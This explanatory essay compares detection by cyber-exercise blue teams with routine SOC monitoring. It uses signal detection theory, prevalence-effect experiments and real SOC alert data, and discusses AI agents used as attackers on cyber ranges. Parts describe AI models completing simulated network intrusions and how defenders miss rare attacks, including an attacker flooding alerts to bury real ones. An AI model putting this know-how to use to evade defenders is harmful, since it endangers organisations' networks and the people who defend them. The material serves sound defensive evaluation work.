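# Heightened vigilance of exercise defenders compared with routine security operations

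## Scheduled trials and everyday security monitoring

Organisations practise defending their computer networks in cyber exercises, where a blue team of defenders protects a network against a red team of attackers for a set period. The defenders know the dates in advance. Routine monitoring is the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. A SOC works all year without knowing when an attack will come or whether one is already under way. AI systems can now carry out long intrusions unaided, and organisers have begun to use them as attackers in live exercises. The rate at which exercise defenders catch an AI intruder may not be a fair guide to the rate at which ordinary SOCs would.

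The vigilance gap, as the term is used here, is the difference in detection between defenders who expect an attack and defenders in routine conditions, when the attacker, network and software are the same. For example, suppose an AI agent with an employee's stolen password signs in to a company network, lists the machines it can reach and tries the same password on a file server. The company's security software flags the unusual sign-in with one medium-severity alert, an automatic notice that some activity may be malicious. On the first morning of an exercise, half a dozen people are watching their screens for such an alert. One of them opens it within minutes, everyone assumes it is the red team, and they cut the machine off the network. At three o'clock on a Tuesday morning in a working SOC, one analyst is on shift with a full queue. Nearly every unusual sign-in this analyst has opened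 all year came from somebody travelling or setting up a new phone. The analyst may reach the alert by five, and may well close it as another traveller.

### Who does what in a SOC

There are thousands of security operations centres (SOCs), no two organised exactly alike, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a standard handbook from the US not-for-profit research company MITRE. In the smallest, security is an extra duty for someone with another job. Larger SOCs usually divide the work into tiers. First-tier analysts watch the alert queue and do triage, deciding which alerts deserve a closer look. The security site GBHackers also lists checking that the sensors are working and collecting background for investigators among their duties. Second-tier analysts take the serious cases, work out how far an attack has spread, and contain it, as Palo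 Alto Networks' *What Is a Security Operations Center (SOC)?* describes the role. The most experienced analysts, in the third tier, hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed.

Most of what these analysts see comes from two kinds of product. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from machines, network equipment and other infrastructure, and raises an alert when they match a detection rule. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each laptop or server, where it records activity, raises alerts and may block attacks. In the example above, the SIEM alert would give the account, time and place of the sign-in. The EDR record would add which programs then ran on the machine, which is often enough to determine whether the sign-in was malicious. MITRE considers endpoint data generally more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming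 intrusions.

An alert goes through several stages of filtering and review before it is treated as an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, including an ordinary login or a software update. Potentially harmful events are so numerous that the guidance recommends using software to filter them down to a number that people can review. Analysts compare the remaining events with the organisation's criteria for an incident and with known false positives, and declare an incident if the activity meets the criteria. Responders then verify the incident, estimate its severity and rank it against other open incidents, because organisations don't have enough staff to handle them in order of arrival.

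Containment begins only then, unless a product has already acted automatically. It can mean quarantining a malicious file or moving an infected machine to an isolated network. The team has to decide how soon to disconnect a machine, because doing so at once loses the chance to see where else the attacker has been, but waiting and watching gives the attacker time to get further in.

### How a live trial runs

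Most trials take place on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises or for testing AI models. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the UK government's AI Security Institute, Ghanem (2025) contrasts cyber ranges with older "capture the flag" tasks, in which the attacker breaks into a vulnerable server and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Those tasks typically use a handful of machines that can all connect to one another. A good range has several operating systems, barriers between parts of the network, and false leads, so the attacker has to explore and sometimes turn back.

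Besides the red and blue teams, an exercise has a white team, which runs it. In *R-EACTR*, a Carnegie Mellon University guide to exercise design, Dobson, Podnar and colleagues (2017) assign the white team to keep time, introduce scripted events and place observers among the defenders to assess them. Organisers also play people outside the teams. In a 2016 exercise for a US Army cyber team, they acted as the owner of the defended network and made the team brief them under time pressure.

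The military exercises that Dobson and colleagues helped to run lasted from several hours to weeks. Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia organises every year, takes about three days. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, describe a large scoreboard on the wall, more than two thousand participants in 2021, and a winning blue team at the end. Pihelgas, who took part in the March 2026 dress rehearsal, explains that rehearsing helps the organisers to check the network and the scenarios before the main event.

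Exercises have quickly begun to include AI attackers. The same centre's offensive exercise, Crossed Swords, included AI agents in 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) is a red-team member's account of bringing a group of AI attack agents to a two-day US competition for student defenders in March 2026. Research trials can be far smaller. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) had a human comparison group of five people with experience of reading logs, who faced an automated attacker on a network with simulated users.

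Trials report three main measures:

- the detection rate, which is the share of intrusions that the defenders identify;
- the time to detection;
- whether the defenders contain the attacker before it reaches its goal, or failing that, how much it has taken over by then.

"Detection" can mean very different things. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), in which an AI system also did the defending, measures detection time from the attacker's first observable action to the defending side's first alert, log entry or response. By that definition, an alert that nobody opens is a detection. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which also used AI defenders, reports how long the attacker needed to compromise the network and how many machines were compromised. These measures are much closer to what an organisation under attack cares about.

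### The detection chain

For a defender to catch an intrusion, several things have to happen in order. The software must raise an alert, somebody must examine it, that person must recognise it as an attack, and the team must act before the damage is done. The probability of the whole sequence is a product in which each term is conditional on the ones before it:

P(caught) = P(alert raised) × P(examined | alert raised) × P(recognised | examined) × P(acted on in time | recognised)

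A product like this falls quickly when several terms slip at once. The values below are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| Link | What it mainly depends on | Exercise | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert raised | Sensors, detection rules, how quiet the attacker is | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Examined | Length of the queue, people on shift | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Recognised | Skill, context, how likely an attack seems | 0.90 | 0.70 |
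| Acted on in time | Authority to act, cost of disruption, the attacker's speed | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Caught | The product of the four | 0.62 | 0.17 |

None of the routine values is absurdly low, yet the exercise team catches more than three times as many intrusions with the same software.

Whether an alert appears depends mostly on tools. When the AI Security Institute tested AI agents against a copy of one of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. An analyst relying on that product would have had no alerts to examine, however vigilant they were. Expecting an attack affects what happens after an alert appears. People who expect one examine more of the queue, more readily believe that an odd sign-in is hostile, and have already agreed how to respond.

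IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how a red team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA used the same methods on two organisations at once. Staff at one organisation took infected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, the real alerts were among thousands of false ones and nobody responded. The two organisations differed in much besides alertness, so the contrast does not measure the vigilance gap, but it does show that an attack can go unanswered even after it has triggered alerts.

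Time limits matter more against a fast attacker. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, reports that intruders now take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest recorded case took 27 seconds. An analyst who takes two hours to find the right alert and reads it correctly is, in many cases, still too late to stop that move.

The formula leaves out, among other things, automatic blocking and hunting. Some EDR products block attacks without human involvement, so defenders' expectations don't affect the outcome of those attacks. Defenders can also find an intruder by hunting, without an alert to prompt them, and people who know that an attacker is present have a strong reason to hunt. Expectation can therefore partly make up for weak tools. If the exercise team in the table found a quarter of the intrusions that its alerts had failed to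 stop, its total would rise from 62% to about 71%.

The remaining simplification concerns repeated chances. A long intrusion tends to set off several alerts, and the defenders need to recognise only one. If an analyst has a 5% chance of examining and recognising any given alert, the chance of catching at least one of ten independent alerts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a 30% chance per alert, it is 97%. Even a distracted SOC therefore has a fair chance of detecting an attacker who sets off many alerts. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because an analyst who has attributed one strange sign-in to travel will probably attribute the next one to travel too.

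### How exercise defenders differ from routine ones

Several differences push the human links upwards in an exercise:

- Exercise defenders know when the attack will come. Real organisations, as Nelson and colleagues put it, can be certain only that there will be another incident at some point.
- They have few other duties. A working SOC may also manage vulnerabilities, maintain its own tools, study threats and train staff. Organisers do add distractions, such as the forced briefings in the Army exercise, but these last for days at most.
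- They are often hand-picked, or reinforced with outside specialists. A routine shift consists of whoever is on the rota, and MITRE treats staff shortages and turnover as normal.
- They work for a score. A missed attack shows up on the board the same day, whereas a missed attack in a real company may stay unknown for months.
- They can usually isolate a machine without stopping anyone's payroll or production line. MITRE wants real responders to act with care for the business, and a SOC may lack the formal authority to disconnect an important system at all. Organisers can restore part of this cost by deducting points when a service goes down.

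Exercise defenders also don't have to stay watchful through long quiet periods. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, exercises rarely last more than a few days, while a real intruder may install a hidden way in and return to use it many months later. A few other differences put exercise defenders at a disadvantage. Participants in one large exercise that Dobson and colleagues supported found that some of the tools differed from those they would use in real operations, and defenders on a simulated network may have known it for only a few days.

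### What a detection rate is used for

Until recently the question hardly arose for AI, because most tests of AI attackers had no defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much better protected network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stressed that there was still no security team watching. Ghanem suspects that realistic ranges are rare partly because the people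 who could build them are busy defending real networks.

The institute said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and live response. Adding defenders is the sensible next step. A model that can complete an attack on a range without defenders looks much less dangerous if defenders catch it most of the time, and a developer or regulator could reasonably use the detection rate when deciding who gets access to the model and with what safeguards. With the invented figures above, 38 of every 100 intrusions would get through in such a trial, compared with 83 in routine conditions.

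## How expecting an attack changes what an analyst reports

Of the four links in the detection chain, recognition depends most directly on what the analyst believes beforehand. Two analysts with the same training can read the same alert and logs, and one reports an attack while the other closes the alert as a traveller's sign-in. The analyst who caught the attack may be more skilled, or may only be readier to report. A readier analyst would also report many more harmless sign-ins. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used to study radiologists, baggage screeners and people reading email, measures skill and readiness separately.

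### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that an analyst's impression of each alert falls somewhere on a single scale of suspiciousness. Most harmless alerts fall low on the scale, but a few look alarming, such as one triggered by an administrator running an odd script at midnight. A graph of how often harmless alerts fall at each level is a bell curve. Alerts from real attacks form a second bell curve further up the scale, which overlaps the first because a careful attacker can look ordinary. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width, and their standard deviation is the unit of the scale.

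Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the analyst is guessing. The criterion, c, is the point above which the analyst calls an alert an attack, measured from halfway between the peaks. An analyst with a positive c reports an attack only on strong evidence, while one with a negative c reports on slight evidence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the two quantities are independent in theory. Better logs can raise d' without changing c, and news of a coming attack can lower c in an analyst whose skill hasn't changed.

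A hit is a real attack that the analyst reports. A false alarm is a harmless alert that the analyst reports as an attack, so it is the analyst's mistake and not the software's. Their rates are:

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With c = 0, an analyst whose d' is 1 reports 69% of attacks and 31% of harmless alerts, while one whose d' is 3 reports 93% and 7%. For any fixed d', an analyst with a lower c reports more readily, and so catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

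Where the analyst ought to set c depends on how common attacks are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the prevalence, the share of alerts that are real attacks. At the best criterion, the expected cost of ignoring an alert exactly equals the expected cost of reporting it:

p × (height of the attack curve at c) × (cost of a miss) = (1 − p) × (height of the harmless curve at c) × (cost of a false alarm)

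For two bell curves of equal width, the height of the attack curve divided by the height of the harmless curve is e^(d'c). Substituting that and solving for c gives:

best c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

Skill appears in this formula only as the divisor. The logarithm contains prevalence and costs, which can differ a great deal between an exercise and an ordinary week.

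### One analyst, two settings

In this example with invented figures, an analyst has a d' of 3 in both settings, and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. One alert in 100 comes from a real attack in the exercise, compared with one in 10,000 in routine conditions, which is close to the share that researchers have measured in practice. The analyst sets the best criterion in each case.

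| | Exercise | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 0.01% |
| Best criterion c | about 0 | about 1.5 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 49% |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 0.12% |
| Attack alerts in 24,000 | 240 | 2.4 |
| False alarms in 24,000 | about 1,600 | 29 |

The same person, with the same eye for an attack, misses 7% of attack alerts in one setting and 51% in the other. (One intrusion may set off several alerts, so these are not the odds of missing the whole intrusion.)

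If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, an analyst should report anything with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack. Suppose the details of the strange sign-in from the previous section are 20 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an employee. In the exercise, those details raise the chance of an attack from 1% to about one in six, so the analyst should clearly report it. In routine conditions, they raise it from one in 10,000 to about one in 500, so the analyst should close the alert. Both decisions are correct, even though the analyst in routine conditions will occasionally close a real attack.

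Telling this analyst to behave as if an exercise were under way would not help much. With the exercise criterion and routine prevalence, the analyst would catch about one more attack alert in every 24,000 alerts but raise nearly 1,600 more false alarms. Catching one more attack alert is assumed to be worth 100 false alarms.

These results depend heavily on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. If a miss cost 10,000 times as much, the best routine criterion would return to near zero and the hit rate to 93%. Many organisations would put the ratio that high, since a serious breach can cost millions and checking an alert takes minutes. They would then face 1,600 false alarms for every 24,000 alerts. If that is a day's load and each false alarm takes twenty minutes to check, the work would take more than 500 hours a day, or nearly 70 people on eight-hour shifts. Caution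 in routine work can therefore be either a sensible response to the odds or a result of how few alerts a small team can check.

The difference can also widen because a false alarm does less harm in an exercise, where isolating a machine stops nobody's work. If it does a tenth as much harm there as in routine operations, the best criterion for the exercise falls to about −0.8. At that criterion, the analyst reports 99% of attack alerts and wrongly reports 23% of harmless ones.

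Two equal bell curves are an idealisation that alerts may not follow. *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior Toward Phishing* (2018) tested the equal-width version on people judging phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, and the theory worked well there, as the title states. The more serious question is whether people shift their criterion when attacks become rare, as the formula recommends, or change in some other way.

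### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Research on this prevalence effect began with medical images, when radiologists wondered whether studies with many diseased cases could predict performance in screening, where disease is rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. A standard laboratory search task has a target in half of its trials. Older research on vigilance had already suggested that people would find rare items less often, but it used signals that appeared only briefly. An alert in a SOC queue is more like an X-ray, which stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

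Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues then tested this in the laboratory with simulated airport baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when they cut the share of bags containing a weapon from 50% to 1%. Caruso and colleagues report that, across many tasks since then, changing only how often targets appear has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40% or more. Trained radiologists and US airport security officers show the effect too.

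Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the same effect in cybersecurity. Their participants did simulated clerical work, handling 300 emails that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer.

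On a logarithmic curve, accuracy falls by about the same number of percentage points each time the attack rate is divided by the same factor. Going from 20% to 5% lowers accuracy about as much as going from 5% to 1.25%, even though the second step removes far fewer attacks. If the curve continued to the 0.01% of the worked example, the further loss would be about one and a half times the loss between 20% and 1%. The curve can't continue for ever, because accuracy can't fall below zero, and three attacks per person is little evidence for predicting accuracy at one in 10,000. Still, laboratory tests at 1% or 5% probably understate how much the rarity of attacks lowers accuracy in a SOC.

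Sawyer and Hancock call one consequence the prevalence paradox. When automatic filters remove more of the attacks, people become less likely to notice the few that get through. The filter is still well worth having, but the gain is smaller than its block rate suggests. An earlier paper, *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), described how an attacker could create the same condition on purpose by flooding a network with activity that the software would flag and a person would easily dismiss, so that real attacks become a smaller share of what the defenders see.

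That earlier paper also reports an experiment much closer to SOC work. At a US Air Force laboratory, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling display of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes and pressed a key whenever a new entry exactly matched one already in its column. The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and a match appeared in either 5% or 20% of updates.

| Share of updates with a match | 8 updates a minute | 16 updates a minute |
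|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% detected | 56% detected |
| 20% | 89% detected | 77% detected |

At the slower speed, rarity made no difference, but at the faster speed it lowered performance by more than 20 percentage points. The overall effect of speed was very clear, but with only six people in each cell, the evidence that speed and rarity compound each other fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.06). If the interaction is real, a defender with time to think may escape the prevalence effect altogether, and an exercise with a light alert load would help its defenders twice over. The task was crude. A program could have found every match, and the volunteers had three seconds to respond, whereas a SOC analyst can return to an alert an hour later.

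In a dissertation, Sawyer (2015) found a similar effect in simulated driving, cyberattack and battlefield tasks. When targets were more frequent, people were more accurate but also rated the work as more demanding. Defenders who finish an exercise exhausted may well have performed better than they do in a quiet week.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists disagree about the mechanism, and the answer affects how to read a trial. One explanation is the criterion shift in the worked example. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before saying "present", so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Caruso and colleagues, who assembled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describe this shift as the consistent finding of visual search research, and an earlier meta-analysis reached the same conclusion.

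When weapons are rare in simulated baggage, searchers also declare a bag clear more quickly and look at fewer of the objects in it, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They can't report a weapon they never looked at, however low their criterion. Some misses may also come from a motor bias, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as people getting used to making the "absent" response and sometimes making it too early. An analyst who has closed three hundred alerts in a row might close the next one too early for the same reason.

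A third account is that rarity reduces sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, had people sort legitimate emails from fraudulent ones and found that a low share of phishing could reduce sensitivity. Participants detected phishing at close to chance level throughout, which leaves little room to measure a decline, so this result deserves less weight than the visual search findings.

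Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, give better evidence that more than the criterion changes. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. In some blocks they added 50 displays, all or half of which contained a T, and told the students afterwards whether a T had been present. In these blocks the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and took longer before answering "absent". Their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2% in every condition, whereas a lower criterion alone should have produced more false alarms.

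Quitting early lowers a SOC analyst's sensitivity to an alert, because sensitivity depends on how much of the evidence the analyst examines. Suppose the analyst in the worked example normally checks two equally informative and independent sources, such as the sign-in log and the EDR record of what ran afterwards. If the analyst checks only one, d' falls from 3 to about 2.1. With routine prevalence and the same costs, the best achievable hit rate then drops from 49% to 13%. Saving a few minutes on each alert could therefore matter more than the shift in criterion.

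If expecting an attack only lowers analysts' threshold for reporting one, exercise defenders detect more attacks but also raise more false alarms, and a routine team that copied them would have more false alarms than it could handle. If it makes them look further into each alert, they are better at detecting attacks but take longer. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from detection rates alone. They would also have to measure how often the defenders blamed the red team for harmless activity and how long they spent on each alert.

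The effect also depends on whether people get feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rare targets made people more cautious about reporting them only when they received feedback after each answer. When targets are rare, they repeatedly learn from the feedback that there was nothing there. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks did the opposite and began counting milder cases as targets.

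SOC analysts get more feedback on alerts they correctly dismiss than on attacks they miss. A traveller may confirm that a sign-in was theirs, which tells the analyst that closing the alert was right, but nobody reports back on an attack that everyone missed. Sawyer and colleagues note that monitoring staff often pass suspicious traffic to another team and hear little about the outcome. The criterion shift may affect such a SOC less than the laboratory figures imply. However, the volunteers in the Air Force experiment received no feedback during the 40 minutes and still detected fewer of the rare signals at the faster speed.

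### Telling people what the test is about

The studies described so far varied how often targets appeared. Exercise defenders also know to expect an attack, and a few phishing experiments have varied that knowledge directly. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to play the role of an employee and manage 50 emails, but told only half of them that the study was about spotting phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

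Parsons and colleagues found that the informed participants were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, and attributed their improved performance to this rather than to a bias towards answering "phishing". In the terms used above, d' rose, whereas in the worked example only c changed. The longer decision times fit the idea that people who know what is at stake examine more of the evidence. For a SOC, this suggests that expecting an attack can improve detection without adding false alarms. It also means that an exercise may measure a level of skill that the same people don't show on an ordinary day.

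In *The design of phishing studies*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) used data from the same 117 participants. They argued that studies that explicitly ask people to identify phishing may not represent real users, who are rarely reminded of the danger as they read their email. This objection applies almost equally to announced exercises. They also found that performance varied greatly with the type of sender, so a test built on a few emails or one attack scenario could mislead for that reason alone.

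Researchers find it hard to test people without telling them. In *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), an Australian study that sent scam emails to students, every participant knew in advance because the ethics approval required formal consent to the deception. The study cites earlier work in which people who knew they were being tested did better, but also two papers that cast doubt on how much such warnings protect people in the end.

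A narrower warning seems to have less effect. The first of two experiments in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, 2016) varied whether participants were told the base rate, meaning the share of emails that were phishing. Results differed depending on whether participants were judging an email or deciding what to do with it, but not with notice of the base rate or the other changes to the task.

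The set-up probably explains much of this null result. *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019), a later analysis of the same data, describes it. The 152 online workers had all seen a cartoon on how to recognise phishing, and for each of 40 emails they answered the question "Is this a phishing e-mail?" Apart from two attention checks, half of the emails were phishing, compared with fewer than 1% of real emails. With that question repeated and an obvious fraud every few emails, participants had little need to be told that phishing was common. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a SOC analyst would react to learning that a red team will arrive in two days.

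The participants identified 56% of the phishing emails and 77% of the legitimate ones, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.3. Half the emails were fraudulent, so the best c would have been zero if both kinds of mistake mattered equally. Even people looking for phishing therefore leaned towards trusting what they read. They were 85% confident on average, but right 67% of the time.

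### Likelihood, scrutiny and knowing what to look for

Defenders who are told about an exercise in advance know that an attack is likely, that someone will judge their response, and often roughly what kind of attack to expect. Each of these can change detection on its own, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported influence on what people report is how likely they believe a target is. Some experiments have changed people's beliefs about prevalence without changing the real prevalence. In one that Caruso and colleagues review, researchers told participants that they had missed targets in displays that had none. The participants became readier to answer "present" and caught more of the real, rare targets. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer, reversing the usual pattern. Becker and colleagues also concluded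 that their extra displays worked mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback was not essential. Announcing an exercise should have a similar effect, even if the flow of ordinary alerts stays the same.

Being observed seems to affect detection separately from expecting an attack. One experiment, which Becker and colleagues summarise in a sentence, recorded participants on video while they searched. Detection improved overall, but the prevalence effect was as large as before, so participants were still relatively bad at finding rare targets. If that carries over to a SOC, watching analysts more closely would raise detection somewhat without making them expect an attack as an exercise team does. However, this is a single result from a simple search task, and a camera is milder scrutiny than a scoreboard in front of two thousand people.

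Scores and prizes also influence vigilance. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared the effects of reward and prevalence on performance and found that prevalence had the stronger effect. Still, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. A blue team's score gives it a similar incentive, but the score probably accounts for less of its vigilance than the near-certainty of an attack.

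Knowing what to look for works differently, because it helps people find specific targets. In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared there. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that the benefit came from people looking first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing most, not from inspecting more items or lowering their criterion.

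Defenders who have read the exercise scenario, or who remember last year's red team, know which tools the attackers favour and which servers they are targeting, and they look there first. The advantage should shrink against an attacker who works differently. For example, a blue team may know that the attacker is an AI agent, which nobody in a routine SOC would know. The team might then watch for bursts of commands at machine speed, and do no better than usual against an agent that works slowly.

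The experiment by Parsons and colleagues mixes two of these influences. Both groups knew they were in a study, so general scrutiny was much the same for each. The informed group learned that there was phishing to find and that phishing was what mattered, and the comparison can't separate the two. Canfield and colleagues cite lie-detection research suggesting that the two are linked anyway. People detect deception better when they know that some has taken place, because they make better sense of the cues.

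### From students and email users to SOC analysts

Few participants in these experiments worked in security; most were students, online workers, local volunteers or base personnel. Pattinson, Jerram and colleagues (2012), in *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?*, warn that their student subjects don't necessarily represent even ordinary email users, let alone security analysts.

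Expertise does not seem to remove the prevalence effect. It appeared in the radiologists and airport officers, and Caruso and colleagues found that experts who identify abnormal blood cells showed the same shift as novices when they received feedback. General technical training does not make people good at spotting deception either. In the experiment by Parsons and colleagues, participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall. SOC analysts probably also find rare targets less reliably than common ones.

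The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to analysts. They can do things that the participants couldn't, such as pulling more logs, asking the account's owner or handing the case to a colleague. All of these raise sensitivity, and the worked example's d' of 3 is a guess at the resulting level. Someone whose sensitivity is close to zero, like the email users in Sarno and Neider, gains little from expecting an attack and raises more false alarms. With very high sensitivity, a person recognizes attacks without a warning. Expectation makes the most difference at intermediate sensitivity, which is probably where a competent analyst facing a careful intruder would be.

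Laboratory scores may also be poor predictors of behaviour outside the laboratory. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave a phishing test to people who had already let researchers monitor their home computers. The scores resembled those of the earlier online workers, so the test gave stable results. But the scores did not predict whether someone's computer had malicious software or files, or had contacted malicious web addresses. In the later analysis, Canfield and colleagues did find a weak link between malicious files and how well people's confidence tracked their correct answers, but 84 of the 93 computers with usable data had such files, which left few clean machines for comparison. Home computers pick up malicious files in many ways unrelated to judging emails, so the missing correlation doesn't show that the test measures nothing. Still, it is a reason not to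 treat a laboratory or exercise score as a forecast of what the same people will catch at work.

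## Alert volume, tiring attention and short staffing in routine operations

Most of the experiments described so far gave people one kind of target to find and little else to do. Analysts in a working SOC look for rare attacks in a constant stream of alerts, often at night and between other jobs. Some of the most detailed measurements of such a stream come from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which gave researchers 115.6 million network alerts that its SOC received on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted the alerts by cause and compared them with the SOC's own forensic reports on successful attacks in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024).

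### What fills the queue

Nine people staff this SOC, which monitors thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. They received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. The number fell partly because the SOC had improved its rules and installed a router that automatically blocks addresses that show the clearest signs of attack. Both figures leave out alerts from software on individual machines, so the true load was higher.

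For the second period, Yang and colleagues divided the alerts they could explain into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or did damage | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | Somebody hostile tried and failed | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate reason | 48.91% |
| Unknown | The researchers could not determine the cause | 23.72% |

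Nearly all the attack attempts were scans, in which an outsider probes many machines for a way in. The benign triggers were more varied. About 2.5 million were notices that the monitoring system had failed to log something, and 1.4 million came mostly from websites that the centre hosted for partner organisations. Another 2.7 million, almost a fifth of all alerts, came from outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. Some harmless scanners were missing from the SOC's records. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking router. Frequent testing gives analysts practice at spotting attacks, but it probably also gets them used to deciding that a strange scan is only a test.

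The 0.01% figure depends heavily on one intrusion. Three attacks succeeded during the period and set off 1,114 alerts, of which 1,101 came from that intrusion, 12 from another attack and one from the third. Without that intrusion, about one alert in a million would have come from a true attack. Some of the unknown alerts may also have come from attacks that everyone missed, so the count of three attacks is a minimum.

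The noisy break-in shows how long an attack can go unanswered even when it sets off many alerts. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker found a database account with no password. Two minutes later the attacker had downloaded files to the database's server and begun using it to scan other networks. The break-in itself raised no alert, but the scanning did, and over the next three and a half hours the server set off about 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in four hours on this network. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11 and cut the server off. At the average speed given earlier, an intruder would have reached a second machine about three hours before that. If the attacker had stayed quiet after getting in, there might have been no alerts.

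The defenders did better against the attack that set off only one alert. Somebody with an internal account was mining Bitcoin on the centre's computers, and the SOC caught it from that one alert among 24,921 that day. The SOC had written a rule specifically for this behaviour after the network monitor missed an earlier mining case. Detection is therefore still possible in a long queue if the alert is specific enough to stand out. Over the four years, the network monitor led to the discovery of seven of the eleven known attacks. The owners of the stolen accounts reported two, and other people or tools found the other two.

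### Why almost every alert is harmless

Improving the detection software helps less than one might expect. Stefan Axelsson explained why more than two decades ago, and a recent survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, treats the argument as still valid. Let p be the share of all logged events that belong to attacks, h the share of attack events that raise an alert, and f the share of harmless events that do. Then:

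share of alerts that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a network logs ten million events a day, of which 100 belong to an attack. A detector that flags 99% of attack events and 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 99 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real. Detecting every attack event would add just one real alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the share of real alerts to 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

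The same formula explains why exercise defenders see a smaller share of false alerts. If a cyber range logs 100,000 events instead of ten million, and the red team still produces 100 of them, this detector raises 99 real alerts and about 100 false ones. The software and the attack are the same, but the range has fewer employees doing the odd but harmless things that trigger false alerts.

Some practitioners also estimate that only about 1% of their alerts are real. The title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, which the team still had to look at. The researchers interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK, and surveyed 20 practitioners. One survey respondent estimated that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in every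 200.

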